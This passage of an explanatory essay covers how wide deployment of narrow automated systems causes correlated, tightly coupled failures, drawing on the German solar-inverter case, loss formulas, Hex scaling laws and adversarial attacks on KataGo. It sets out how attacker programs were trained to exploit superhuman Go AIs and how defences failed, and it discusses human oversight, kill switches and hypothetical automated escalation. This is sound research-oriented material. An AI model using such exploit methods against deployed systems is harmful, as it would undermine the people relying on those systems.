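# Narrow automated systems at scale: how more computing power and wider deployment affect the harm they can do, and the defences proposed

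## What narrow systems are, and what it means to scale them

A narrow automated system is a program or machine that does one kind of task. Examples include programs that trade shares, filters that websites use to tell human visitors from bots, software that drives a robotaxi and software that proposes targets to an army. Some consist of a few rules that a programmer wrote, and others are large models that learned from data. Researchers disagree about how much damage such systems can do as computing power and the number of copies grow. The disagreement depends on some distinctions that are easy to miss, above all the one between improving a system and running more copies of it.

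Share trading shows how ordinary narrow automation has become. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank research bulletin, puts algorithmic trading at 60 to 70 per cent of share dealing in the United States and other major markets. It describes this trading as based on machine learning, which is probably too strong. The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* gives 2022 estimates for algorithmic trading of every sort, and the range is nearly the same, at 60 to 73 per cent of American share volume, with 40 to 50 per cent for European shares and more than 70 per cent for futures. *Market Rally Helps US Stock Turnover To Top $1T A Day* (Shekhawat, 2026) cites average daily trading of $1.03 trillion in American shares for January 2026, so a share of 60 to 70 per cent would be roughly $620 billion to $720 billion a day. Cboe's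 *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026) still counted 17.42 billion shares a day in July, a much quieter month than June.

### Narrow by construction and narrow by assignment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as a system designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Narrow systems range from fixed rules, such as "sell if the price falls below 40", to trained models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually make a trained model. They collect examples that pair an input with the right answer (such as a web request and whether a person or a bot sent it), adjust the model until it reproduces those answers, and then test it on examples they held back. Because there is only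 one task, the tester knows what to measure and which inputs to expect, and others can repeat the measurement.

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is not built for one particular task. Its developers hide words in an enormous body of text and train the model to fill them in, which leads it to form an internal representation of language that is useful for many tasks. A company can then confine the model to a single task, either through written instructions or by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of that task. The result may look just like an older, purpose-built screening program to an outsider, but Wang and colleagues argue that it is still a general-purpose model, because fine-tuning only modifies a model that already works. The company can adapt the model without knowing how it was built, and without the original developer knowing what it is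 used for.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) instead classes most of these large models as narrow because people must re-instruct or retrain them whenever the setting changes in a way that matters. By that test, a system that needs a hundred human interventions per deployment is narrower than one that needs ten. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) looks at purpose and calls a system specialised if it offers outsiders a few well-specified services, however complicated its internal workings. The test of purpose is more practical for questions of harm. On this usage, a narrow system is any automated system built for one kind of task or confined to it. This includes a general-purpose model in a narrow role, even though much of its ability goes unused.

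General-purpose models take over more narrow jobs each year, largely because of cost. Developing a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, but adapting an existing one to a new job can take no more than a page of instructions, whereas a purpose-built model usually has to be rebuilt for each new task. Wang and colleagues cite uses in hiring, lending and housing decisions, and Anand and colleagues report that private investors increasingly ask language models for financial advice. A language model that sorts job applications keeps its other abilities, and only instructions, filters and withheld permissions restrict it to sorting, whereas even a malfunctioning bot filter cannot write an email. The language model is also harder to test for safety, because high scores on general tests are a weak guide to how well it will do its specific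 job.

### Better systems, and more of them

Capability scaling means improving a system's performance by giving it more computing power, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists computing power, data and better algorithms as the drivers of steady gains across many fields. The extra computing power can be used to train the system or to let the finished system work longer on each answer. A chess program given ten times as long for each move will play better, but it is still one program playing one game. Trading has also seen a good deal of capability scaling. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) traces a development from fixed rules to machine-learning systems that use large amounts of data and computation and adjust as the market moves.

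Deployment scale covers how many copies of a system are running, how many decisions they make, and how much money, equipment or force those decisions direct. It can grow enormously while capability stays the same. German solar power is an unusually clear example.

A solar installation feeds the grid through an inverter, a device that turns the panels' direct current into alternating current. The European grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz, which rises when power stations produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less. Until 2011, German installations followed a simple rule to disconnect if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by the association of European grid operators, explains that an unusual frequency can mean that part of the local network has been cut off from the main grid, and that a generator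 that keeps that part live endangers people. The rule was harmless with a few thousand installations, but it became dangerous as they multiplied, even though the inverters had become no more capable. According to the German economics ministry (BMWi), in *Grid-related ancillary services*, a study by the consulting firm Ecofys found that in sunny conditions the rule would disconnect about 9 gigawatts of solar power at the same instant. That is the output of nine to thirteen large power stations, and the reserve for the whole interconnected European grid could replace only 3 gigawatts.

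*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) points out that European law has a measure for each kind of scale. The AI Act's measure is based mainly on capability. A general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Digital Services Act's measure is based on reach, with extra duties for platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Hacker and colleagues worry that a threshold for computing power misses small systems deep inside critical infrastructure. Neither law would have covered the German inverters, because they were not trained and had no users.

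### Correlated failure

Correlated failure occurs when many copies of a system, or many similar systems, go wrong at the same time for the same reason. Suppose a firm has 1,000 machines and each breaks down, on average, one day in a thousand. If the breakdowns are unrelated, about one machine is out of order on a typical day, and a small repair crew can cope. If instead all the machines share a fault that a single event can trigger, they all stop together, on average one day in a thousand, and work normally the rest of the time. Both cases average one breakdown a day, so a firm that looks only at averages cannot tell them apart.

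ENTSO-E notes that the grid's frequency is identical from Portugal to Poland and from Denmark to Turkey, apart from effects that last a few seconds at most, so every inverter with the same setting would receive the trigger at the same time. The continental reserve was only large enough to cover the loss of about 3 gigawatts of generation, which grid operators regard as a normal mishap.

Using identical copies is the most obvious way to get correlated failures, but not the only one. Hacker and colleagues distinguish between hundreds of applications relying on one model and different institutions training separate models that make the same mistakes because their data is similar. How common the second case is depends partly on how one measures it. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) accepts that separately trained models often give strikingly similar answers, but points out that calling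 them "too similar" requires an assumption about how much independent models would agree. For example, two models may both fail a question only because it is hard.

Economists and philosophers discuss the same problem under the name of algorithmic monoculture, in which a single algorithm makes all the decisions of a certain type. The best-known result is from Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021). As *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises it, everyone can end up worse off when many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than what each used before, because they now all make the same errors. An applicant underrated by one employer's program can try another employer, but that doesn't help if the other employer uses the same program. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that using a variety of algorithms has an informational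 advantage, provided that the shared algorithm is only as good as each of its rivals. This condition matters because firms often adopt a common system because it is better.

### Tight coupling and Perrow's normal accidents

In correlated failure, the copies don't need to be in contact with one another. In a tightly coupled system, the parts are connected so directly that when one fails, the failure can spread before anyone can intervene. This sense of "tight coupling" comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who took up the subject after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set out his theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

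In a tightly coupled system, as Perrow described it, processes cannot wait until somebody attends to them, the steps have to come in one order, and only one method leads to the result. Supplies, equipment and staff have little slack, so any buffer or substitute must be designed in, whereas people can often improvise one in a loosely coupled system. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary for people who work on patient safety, applies the distinction to medicine. It describes many health organisations as complex but only hospitals as tightly coupled, because a process there, once begun, has to finish within a certain time.

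Besides coupling, the theory depends on interactive complexity, the tendency of separate small failures to combine in ways that no designer expected and no operator can understand in time. One of Perrow's examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a submerged wreck on the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. The crew, perhaps not realising that it was an oil fire, fought it with water, which spread the oil. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he held that they are bound to happen eventually in a system with both properties, even if they are rare.

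Perrow (2012) also kept the term "normal accident" for a fairly small class of disasters. In a normal accident, he writes in *Getting to Catastrophe*, everyone has tried very hard to play safe. He argues that Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima do not qualify because managers there had neglected safety or ignored warnings, and that complexity and coupling made those disasters worse but did not cause them. It is worth asking whether managers made similar mistakes before any accident with an automated system, since people can easily mistake bad management for an unforeseeable interaction.

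Engineers have objected to Perrow's pessimism more than to his diagnosis. He concluded that some dangerous systems should not exist, because each added safety device makes them more complex. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, grant that this happens. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and led to a partial meltdown. But they argue that backup devices are among the least effective ways to make a system safer. Designers can also remove the hazard or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control loosens the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest, because Perrow had also used air traffic control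 as an example of successful loosening, and his 2012 essay recommends building systems from modules so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others.

The solar problem had tight coupling as well as correlated failure. A grid has to balance supply and demand at every moment. If 9 gigawatts vanished at 50.2 hertz, the frequency would swing from too high to too low. At 49.5 hertz, protective settings would also disconnect other German plants, including wind farms and small hydroelectric stations, with a combined capacity of 27 gigawatts. At 49 hertz and below, the grid automatically cuts off some customers to keep power on for the rest. In ENTSO-E's simulations, which used deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the first round of cuts did not stop the fall at times of high solar and wind output.

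Germany responded by changing the rule for when solar installations switch off. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reports delays because network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers were all involved. Solar installations now switch off in stages at different frequencies, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability*, and inverters across Europe have had to do this since 2018.

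### Three defences

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses or limits activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. For example, a stock exchange may halt trading after prices drop by a set percentage. The rule is meant to interrupt a runaway process, such as selling that sets off more selling, in the seconds or minutes before anyone could react. The old solar cut-off was also a circuit breaker, and it was dangerous because so many installations used the same threshold.

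A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person agrees, so that the person can catch a wrong decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches, ready to cut short a run of wrong decisions, usually with a kill switch that stops the system at once. Either arrangement can fail through automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

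Staged deployment means releasing a system, or a change to one, to a small share of users or places first and widening the release only if nothing goes wrong. It is meant to limit a mistake to a few copies of the system when it would otherwise have hit all of them at once. It works best against faults that appear even in a small group, whereas a trial of the 50.2-hertz rule on a thousand roofs would have revealed no problem.

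## The argument from scale, and the reply that narrow systems stay bounded

Germany's solar inverters endangered a continental power grid without any intelligence at all. The argument from scale generalises from cases like this one. Any fast automated system could do great harm, however limited its abilities, if people install enough copies and connect them to something that matters. No single text sets out the whole argument, but its parts are common in writing about AI risk. It runs roughly as follows:

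1. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a useful system spreads widely and a fault in the original reaches every copy.
2. Automated systems act faster than people can notice a mistake and intervene.
3. Copies of one system, and separate systems that resemble each other, tend to fail at the same time.
4. People connect the outputs of these systems directly to money, machinery or weapons.

The conclusion of the argument from scale is that a single fault or misuse of a narrow system can do very great harm, even if the system can do nothing outside its own task.

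The argument from scale requires all its premises to be true at once. Ten thousand chess programs with the same bug would lose ten thousand games quickly and simultaneously, but this would harm nobody, because the programs control only the chess pieces.

This conclusion is compatible with the better-known worry about machines that outthink people. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) sort possible disasters by how powerful the AI is, and find that different kinds dominate at each level. They want safety work to fit each stage of development. If they are right, a method for controlling a very capable future system may do nothing about the dangers of a crude present one. A biological virus shows that something narrow can be deadly. It can kill a far more complicated animal just by getting past the immune system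 and multiplying faster than the body can respond.

### The case for each premise

The easiest premise to defend is that successful programs get copied. A company with a working program has good reason to sell it again, and rivals who see it work have good reason to build something similar. Each buyer also gets the program's flaws. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, describe a program from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors use to treat sepsis, so it relied partly on doctors having already suspected the condition. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

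In 1960, long before modern AI, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines that act too quickly and irreversibly for their owners to correct them. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, apply the same thought to war. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm and ignored it. An automated system programmed to retaliate might have done so immediately. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a possible "flash war", in which one country's automated defences mistake an error for an attack and strike back, the other country's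 defences respond in kind, and the fighting escalates too quickly for anyone to stop it. No such war has happened, but they cite as a precedent the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which trading programs reacted to one another.

The inverters in section one illustrate how similar systems fail together by accident, but shared weaknesses also help attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical of most catastrophic scenarios, mention the worms of the 2000s, programs that spread from computer to computer by exploiting flaws in Microsoft Windows. So many people used Windows that attackers had good reason to spend a great deal of time on a single flaw. Attackers can also use scale themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues expect attackers to run millions of AI systems in parallel, and argue that a shortage of human operators would not limit autonomous weapons as it does remote-controlled ones.

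People choose whether to connect a narrow system to money and machinery. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, call modern machine learning powerful in many ways but "profoundly fragile" in others. They expect accidents to do more harm as it becomes part of financial markets, power plants, hospitals and weapons. A fragile program that is only a nuisance on a researcher's laptop can injure someone if it controls a valve.

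### From a failure to a loss

The argument is easier to test once somebody separates the failure of a system from the harm that follows. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from one automated decision as a product:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails, for example by approving a loan it should have refused. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average size of the loss when there is harm. Most testing aims to reduce P(F). Srivastava and Sah care more about P(H | F, A), because two firms can use the same model, with the same error rate, and lose very different amounts.

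Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender with 1,000 applications a month. Its model fails on 3 per cent of them, or 30, and each harmful failure costs $50,000 in fines, legal fees and damage to the firm's reputation. If the process runs almost without people, 85 per cent of the failures go through, which makes 25.5 harmful decisions and a loss of $1,275,000 a month. If staff review every approval above $10,000 and catch 85 per cent of the failures, only 4.5 go through and the loss is $225,000. The reviewers save $1,050,000 and cost $100,000. Srivastava and Sah invented all these figures to show the arithmetic, and they leave measuring real ones to later research. The example is therefore not evidence that reviewers catch 85 per cent of failures, and automation bias is a reason to expect them to catch fewer.

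Srivastava and Sah's measure of automation combines three scores: who makes the decision, how hard it is to override, and how slowly anyone notices a failure. The overall level is the highest of the three, on the principle that one gap is enough for a failure to do harm. A program with an excellent kill switch still counts as highly automated if nobody notices a failure in time to use it. They also show that if every failed output does harm once it takes effect, then P(H | F, A) is simply the share of failed outputs that take effect. This is useful because engineers can measure how quickly a kill switch works or how often a reviewer blocks a bad decision.

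Srivastava and Sah conclude that firms with highly automated systems should move money from improving their models to improving oversight. This doesn't follow from the formula alone, because the factors multiply, so halving the model's error rate saves exactly as much as halving the share of errors that go through. Oversight is the better investment only where it is cheaper to improve, which is plausible for a firm that has spent years on its model and very little on overseeing it.

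Two of the formula's assumptions cause problems when there are many copies of a system. The first is that the failure rate does not depend on the level of automation. Srivastava and Sah admit that it might, since a firm may test a highly automated system more thoroughly, or the system may handle so many decisions that it meets more of the unusual cases it can't handle. The second is that harm requires a failure, yet every German inverter worked as designed. Applying the formula to that case means treating all the inverters as one system and their shared setting as its failure.

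### The same average, a different worst day

The formula also gives an average, which does not distinguish independent failures from shared ones. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a program, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is 10,000 × 0.001, or 10 a day, whether the copies fail independently or only all together. But if they fail independently, about 10 fail on a typical day, whereas if they only fail together, all 10,000 fail on about one day in 1,000 and none fail on the others.

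| | Copies fail independently | All copies fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Usual day | 4 to 16 failures | No failures |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 316 |
| Likely worst day in ten years | About 23 failures | 10,000 failures |
| Chance of a year with no failures | Practically zero | 69 per cent |

The standard deviation measures how far a day's count typically strays from the average. It is a hundred times larger when the copies fail together, and a hundred is the square root of 10,000. With a million copies it would be a thousand times larger, so the difference grows with deployment scale even if no copy becomes any less reliable. (Traders who share only some of their errors fall between the two extremes, and a similar formula gives their variance.)

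Now suppose the company has a crew that can repair 30 failed copies a day before they do any damage, and each failure beyond those costs $10,000. If the copies fail independently, the crew can nearly always repair them all, and the average loss is less than a cent a day. If they fail together, there are no failures on 999 days out of a thousand and 10,000 on the other day. The crew repairs 30 of them, and the remaining 9,970 cost $99.7 million, an average of $99,700 a day. The expected loss is much higher even though the average number of failures is the same. In the terms of Srivastava and Sah's formula, the chance that a failure becomes harm depends on how many other copies are failing at that moment, as well as on the level of automation.

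Accident records are a poor guide to this risk. The company whose copies fail together will probably get through its first year without a failure, while the other company will have had about 3,650. Comparing the two records would therefore make the more dangerous system look safer.

All the copies can fail at once even if they share only a small part of their risk. If a tenth of each copy's risk came from a common fault, the company would see about nine unrelated failures on a normal day and a total failure once every 27 years on average. Ten years of careful records would probably contain no sign of the common fault, so investigators have to look at what the copies have in common, as Ecofys did with the German inverters.

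### No competence outside the task

Sceptics mostly accept this arithmetic but doubt that real systems combine so many copies, so much speed and so much power with nothing to limit the damage. The most obvious limit is that a narrow system can do only one thing. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), who themselves use Perrow's theory to study AI accidents, write that current AI can do harm only through the power that people put directly under its control. For example, a faulty bot filter can lock visitors out of websites but cannot take money from their bank accounts.

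Narayanan and Kapoor also think that few real tasks require superhuman speed. When one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a tightly scoped tool for the fast part and people keep control of the whole. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and a system can be extremely capable without having much of it.

This is a good reason to think a trading program won't cause other kinds of harm, but a weaker reason to expect its losses to be small. An inverter could only switch off, and even that was dangerous. The harm can also spread beyond what a system controls, since the solar installations could have caused other plants to disconnect from the grid. A system's direct power reliably limits the harm only in a loosely coupled setting.

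The objection also applies better to purpose-built systems than to general-purpose models in narrow jobs, because those models keep their other abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the security principle of "least privilege", which means giving each program access only to what its task requires. To measure how well the limit works, accident investigators would have to separate the damage a system did itself from the damage done by whatever reacted to it. The objection is strong if those reactions usually do little of the damage.

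### Performance that levels off

More computing power may stop improving narrow systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that comes from chance in the events themselves and that no skill can remove. Chess has none, and computers now play it far better than people do. Because elections have a lot of it, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not forecast political events meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them. If most narrow tasks are more like elections than like chess, a firm that multiplies its computing power will soon get no benefit from the extra spending.

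Kapoor has since drawn a different distinction. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, and see a widening gap between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. In their early tests, leading AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected. This distinction is less reassuring about narrow systems than the earlier one, because success is easy to verify in many narrow tasks, such as making money on a trade or telling whether a web request came from a bot.

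Harm can keep growing after a system's performance reaches its ceiling, because the ceiling limits what capability scaling can add but not how widely the system is deployed. A program that never improves again can still run in ten times as many places next year. Irreducible error may even make failures more correlated. If nobody could have foreseen an election result, every good forecasting program gets it wrong on the same night, and so does every fund that trades on the forecasts.

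Researchers can find where a narrow system stops improving by measuring its performance on each task as computing power increases. To estimate the harm it could do, they would also need to know how many copies are running and what those copies control, which companies seldom publish.

### Institutions that respond

The broadest objection is that people respond when machines fail. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies over decades and left people time to adapt. As evidence, they cite their earlier work on about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime, insurance risk or the mistreatment of children. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety was a major reason. They also observe that self-driving companies with worse safety practices did worse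 in business. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence, while Waymo, which they describe as more cautious, took the lead. Finally, they note that regulators introduced new circuit breakers after the flash crash of 2010.

One could add that ordinary caution might prevent the worst cases without any special theory, because the danger of letting a single program run a whole power grid is easy to foresee and many people already distrust AI.

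The evidence about old statistical methods does not fit the conclusion very well. It shows that new techniques spread slowly in sensitive areas, but Narayanan and Kapoor also say that these applications have proliferated, so narrow systems became common using simple methods. As with the inverters, deployment grew without much growth in capability.

The self-driving companies are a better example, although the conditions were favourable because the public knows which company to blame when a car hits somebody. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where it is very hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, and where regulators have been slow to act. They also concede that the prospect of bankruptcy is little comfort if a company is large enough to do enormous damage first.

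The circuit breakers were introduced in response to a crash, which is fine if the first accident is one that a society can withstand. Germany did better with its inverters because engineers identified the problem in advance, but the repairs still took years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. This should expose a program that is bad at its job, but, like staged deployment, it misses faults that appear only at scale.

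To fill the gap, they prefer monitoring, audits, circuit breakers and fail-safes (which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state) to human approval. If a person has to approve every action, they argue, either people approve actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins the business. In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues still think that the speed of human and organisational change, more than AI's capabilities, will determine how fast society changes. But they go further, saying that existing institutions, though a source of stability, need serious reform, and that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks.

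Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, because much of it is classified and it has its own dynamics. They write mainly about companies under civilian regulators, while Hendrycks and colleagues take their most alarming example from war, where no regulator supervises the rival armies. The two works therefore disagree less about narrow systems than their tone suggests.

A fair test would compare, for each industry, the time from the first clear warning to an effective rule with the time it takes the number of systems to double. Institutions can keep up where the rule takes less time than the doubling. Where the rule takes several times longer, most of the systems it has to fix will have been deployed after the warning.

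### Losses that people can reverse

Some failures look severe at first but do little lasting damage. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend designing automated systems so that people can reverse their actions. This may be the most practical suggestion on the sceptical side, because it doesn't require anyone to predict the fault. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, noting that the market recovered quickly from the 2010 crash, but they reply that a flash war would not allow such a recovery.

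Srivastava and Sah put the same difference into their formula. They define risk elasticity as the percentage by which expected loss rises when the level of automation rises by 1 per cent. They expect it to be higher for surgical robots and driverless cars, whose mistakes are often permanent, than for a program that recommends videos, whose mistakes somebody can correct afterwards. This is still a conjecture, because nobody has estimated the elasticity across different fields.

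Whether people can reverse a loss also depends on how many losses happen at once. A technician can restore one computer from a backup in an afternoon. If 10,000 computers fail together, the same technician would need decades, and the business that depends on them may not last a week. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe such a case, in which a single company's AI agent controls almost every consumer device and a malfunction destroys data on a catastrophic scale. Each deletion would be an ordinary mishap if the owner had a copy elsewhere, but the same agent might also control the copies.

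Headline losses are a poor guide to the harm these systems do. A trillion dollars of share value that returns within the hour is a smaller loss than a few lives or a lost archive. Better evidence would be how long it took to restore normal service after each accident, how much of the damage was permanent, and who bore it. For example, prices on an exchange can recover completely while an investor who sold at the bottom stays poorer.

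## Board games and protein models: what more computing power gives a narrow system

Board games are the easiest place to measure whether a narrow system stops improving as its computing power grows. The rules are fixed, the winner is clear, and on a small board a program can work out perfect play, so researchers know the best possible performance in advance. Proteins are a harder test because only laboratory experiments can settle whether a prediction was right.

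### Hex and the price of a rating point

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 programs to play it on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns entirely by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, which leads to better moves than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network to imitate the result of the search. The networks ranged from a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved copies at intervals during training, which gave 2,800 players, ranging from very weak to perfect.

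Jones compared them by Elo rating, as in chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters, and a player with a 400-point lead should win ten games for each one lost. Jones used MoHex, an older program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, to set perfect play at zero, so weaker players have negative ratings.

Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points. A player with ten times its opponent's training compute should therefore win about 95 per cent of their games, and one with twice as much should win about two thirds. Jones points out that the odds are the same in a simple lottery where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with two draws wins two thirds of the time against a player with one.

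The curve that Jones fitted to the best players is approximately

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × n − 4,400

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and n is the number of cells along one side of the board. The formula stops applying at zero, because nobody can play better than perfectly. For a 9×9 board it gives these results:

| Operations in training | Rating | Expected wins against a perfect player |
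|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | −1,130 | 0.15 per cent |
| 10^15 | −620 | 3 per cent |
| 10^16 | −110 | 35 per cent |
| 10^17 | 0 | 50 per cent |
| 10^18 | 0 | 50 per cent |

Increasing compute from 10^15 to 10^16 operations turns a player that almost always loses into a serious opponent, but going from 10^17 to 10^18 adds a hundred times as much compute without improving play. Each extra row on the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so 9×9 needs more than 100,000 times as much as 3×3. Even so, one gaming graphics card could train a perfect 9×9 player in under three hours.

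Jones also varied how many positions the trained programs searched before each move. With ten times as much training compute, a program could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search compute, until it was hardly searching at all. This trade-off matters for wide deployment because a developer trains a system once but runs the search at every decision. A firm that expects its system to make billions of decisions therefore has good reason to spend more on training so that each decision costs less.

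Other games show the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros checked their ratings by matching AlphaZero players against programs that can solve the game, and the scaling law still held. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros studied Connect Four and Pentago, and that a developer can use such laws to choose the best network size for a given budget before training.

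All these games have exact rules, players can see the whole position, and a program can practise them millions of times without risk. Few narrow systems used for consequential work have those advantages. A trading program, for example, cannot replay a day's trading to see how other traders would have responded to a different order. The smooth curves from Hex are therefore probably close to the best case for a narrow system, and Jones suggests that the smoothness could be specific to a game with such simple rules.

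### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

An Elo rating depends on the assumption that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will beat C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this assumption completely. Jones worried that Hex might break it too, and so also tested every player against a single strong opponent. The results were noisier but showed the same pattern. In Go, a much bigger game, the assumption fails badly even for programs that far surpass the best humans.

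Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. Like Jones's players, KataGo had learned from games against itself. Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It began against early, weak versions and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

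The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented the premature pass and repeated the procedure against the patched program. The new attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a weakness that was much harder to fix. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

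Training this attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of a 50-game match when it examined 10 million positions per move, about 2,400 times as many. A single move at that setting takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. Yet the attacker plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it.

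One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a leading KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap that a human professional could expect to use to beat anyone. People have since used the same trick against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Different teams built these programs, so the weakness is a correlated failure of the kind described in section one. It went unnoticed through years of public use.

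KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions typical of the attack. Within months the original attacker hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence for longer and tried two others. KataGo's December 2023 network had received more than twice as much defensive training, but a new attacker beat it in 91 per cent of games at 512 positions per move. The attacker used an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Against the stronger network of May 2024, another version of the ring attack won 56 per cent of games even at 65,536 positions per move.

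Their second defence was an arms race, in which they trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. But the last attacker, with 26 per cent of the defender's compute, won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 positions, and a fresh attacker with less than 5 per cent won 81 per cent at 512. The fresh attacker won only 4 per cent at 4,096 positions, so the arms race did increase the compute needed to beat KataGo. For the third defence they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, whose different design might not share the flaw. It lost 78 per cent of games at 65,536 positions. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never encounter play that exposes its weaknesses.

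Defending against a known attack took little compute, but defending against the next one took much more. In the arms race between attacker and defender, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less compute, training against a varied population of opponents, and updating the defender during an attack.

The attackers had one large advantage, because they could consult a copy of KataGo as often as they liked. An outsider cannot do this with a bank's private trading program, but anyone can do it with a program that is free to download or for sale. The human player's success against other Go programs suggests that a trick learned on an open system can work on a closed one. Go should also have been an easy game in which to build a robust system, because it has few legal moves and the training consists entirely of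 contests. More compute made KataGo far better against ordinary opponents but did not remove mistakes that a novice could learn to avoid in minutes.

### Do larger protein models predict better?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each of the twenty common kinds. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings, often by filling in hidden letters, and can then estimate how probable any sequence is. Biologists use that probability as a rough guide to fitness, meaning how well the protein works. A mutation that makes a sequence very improbable has probably damaged the protein.

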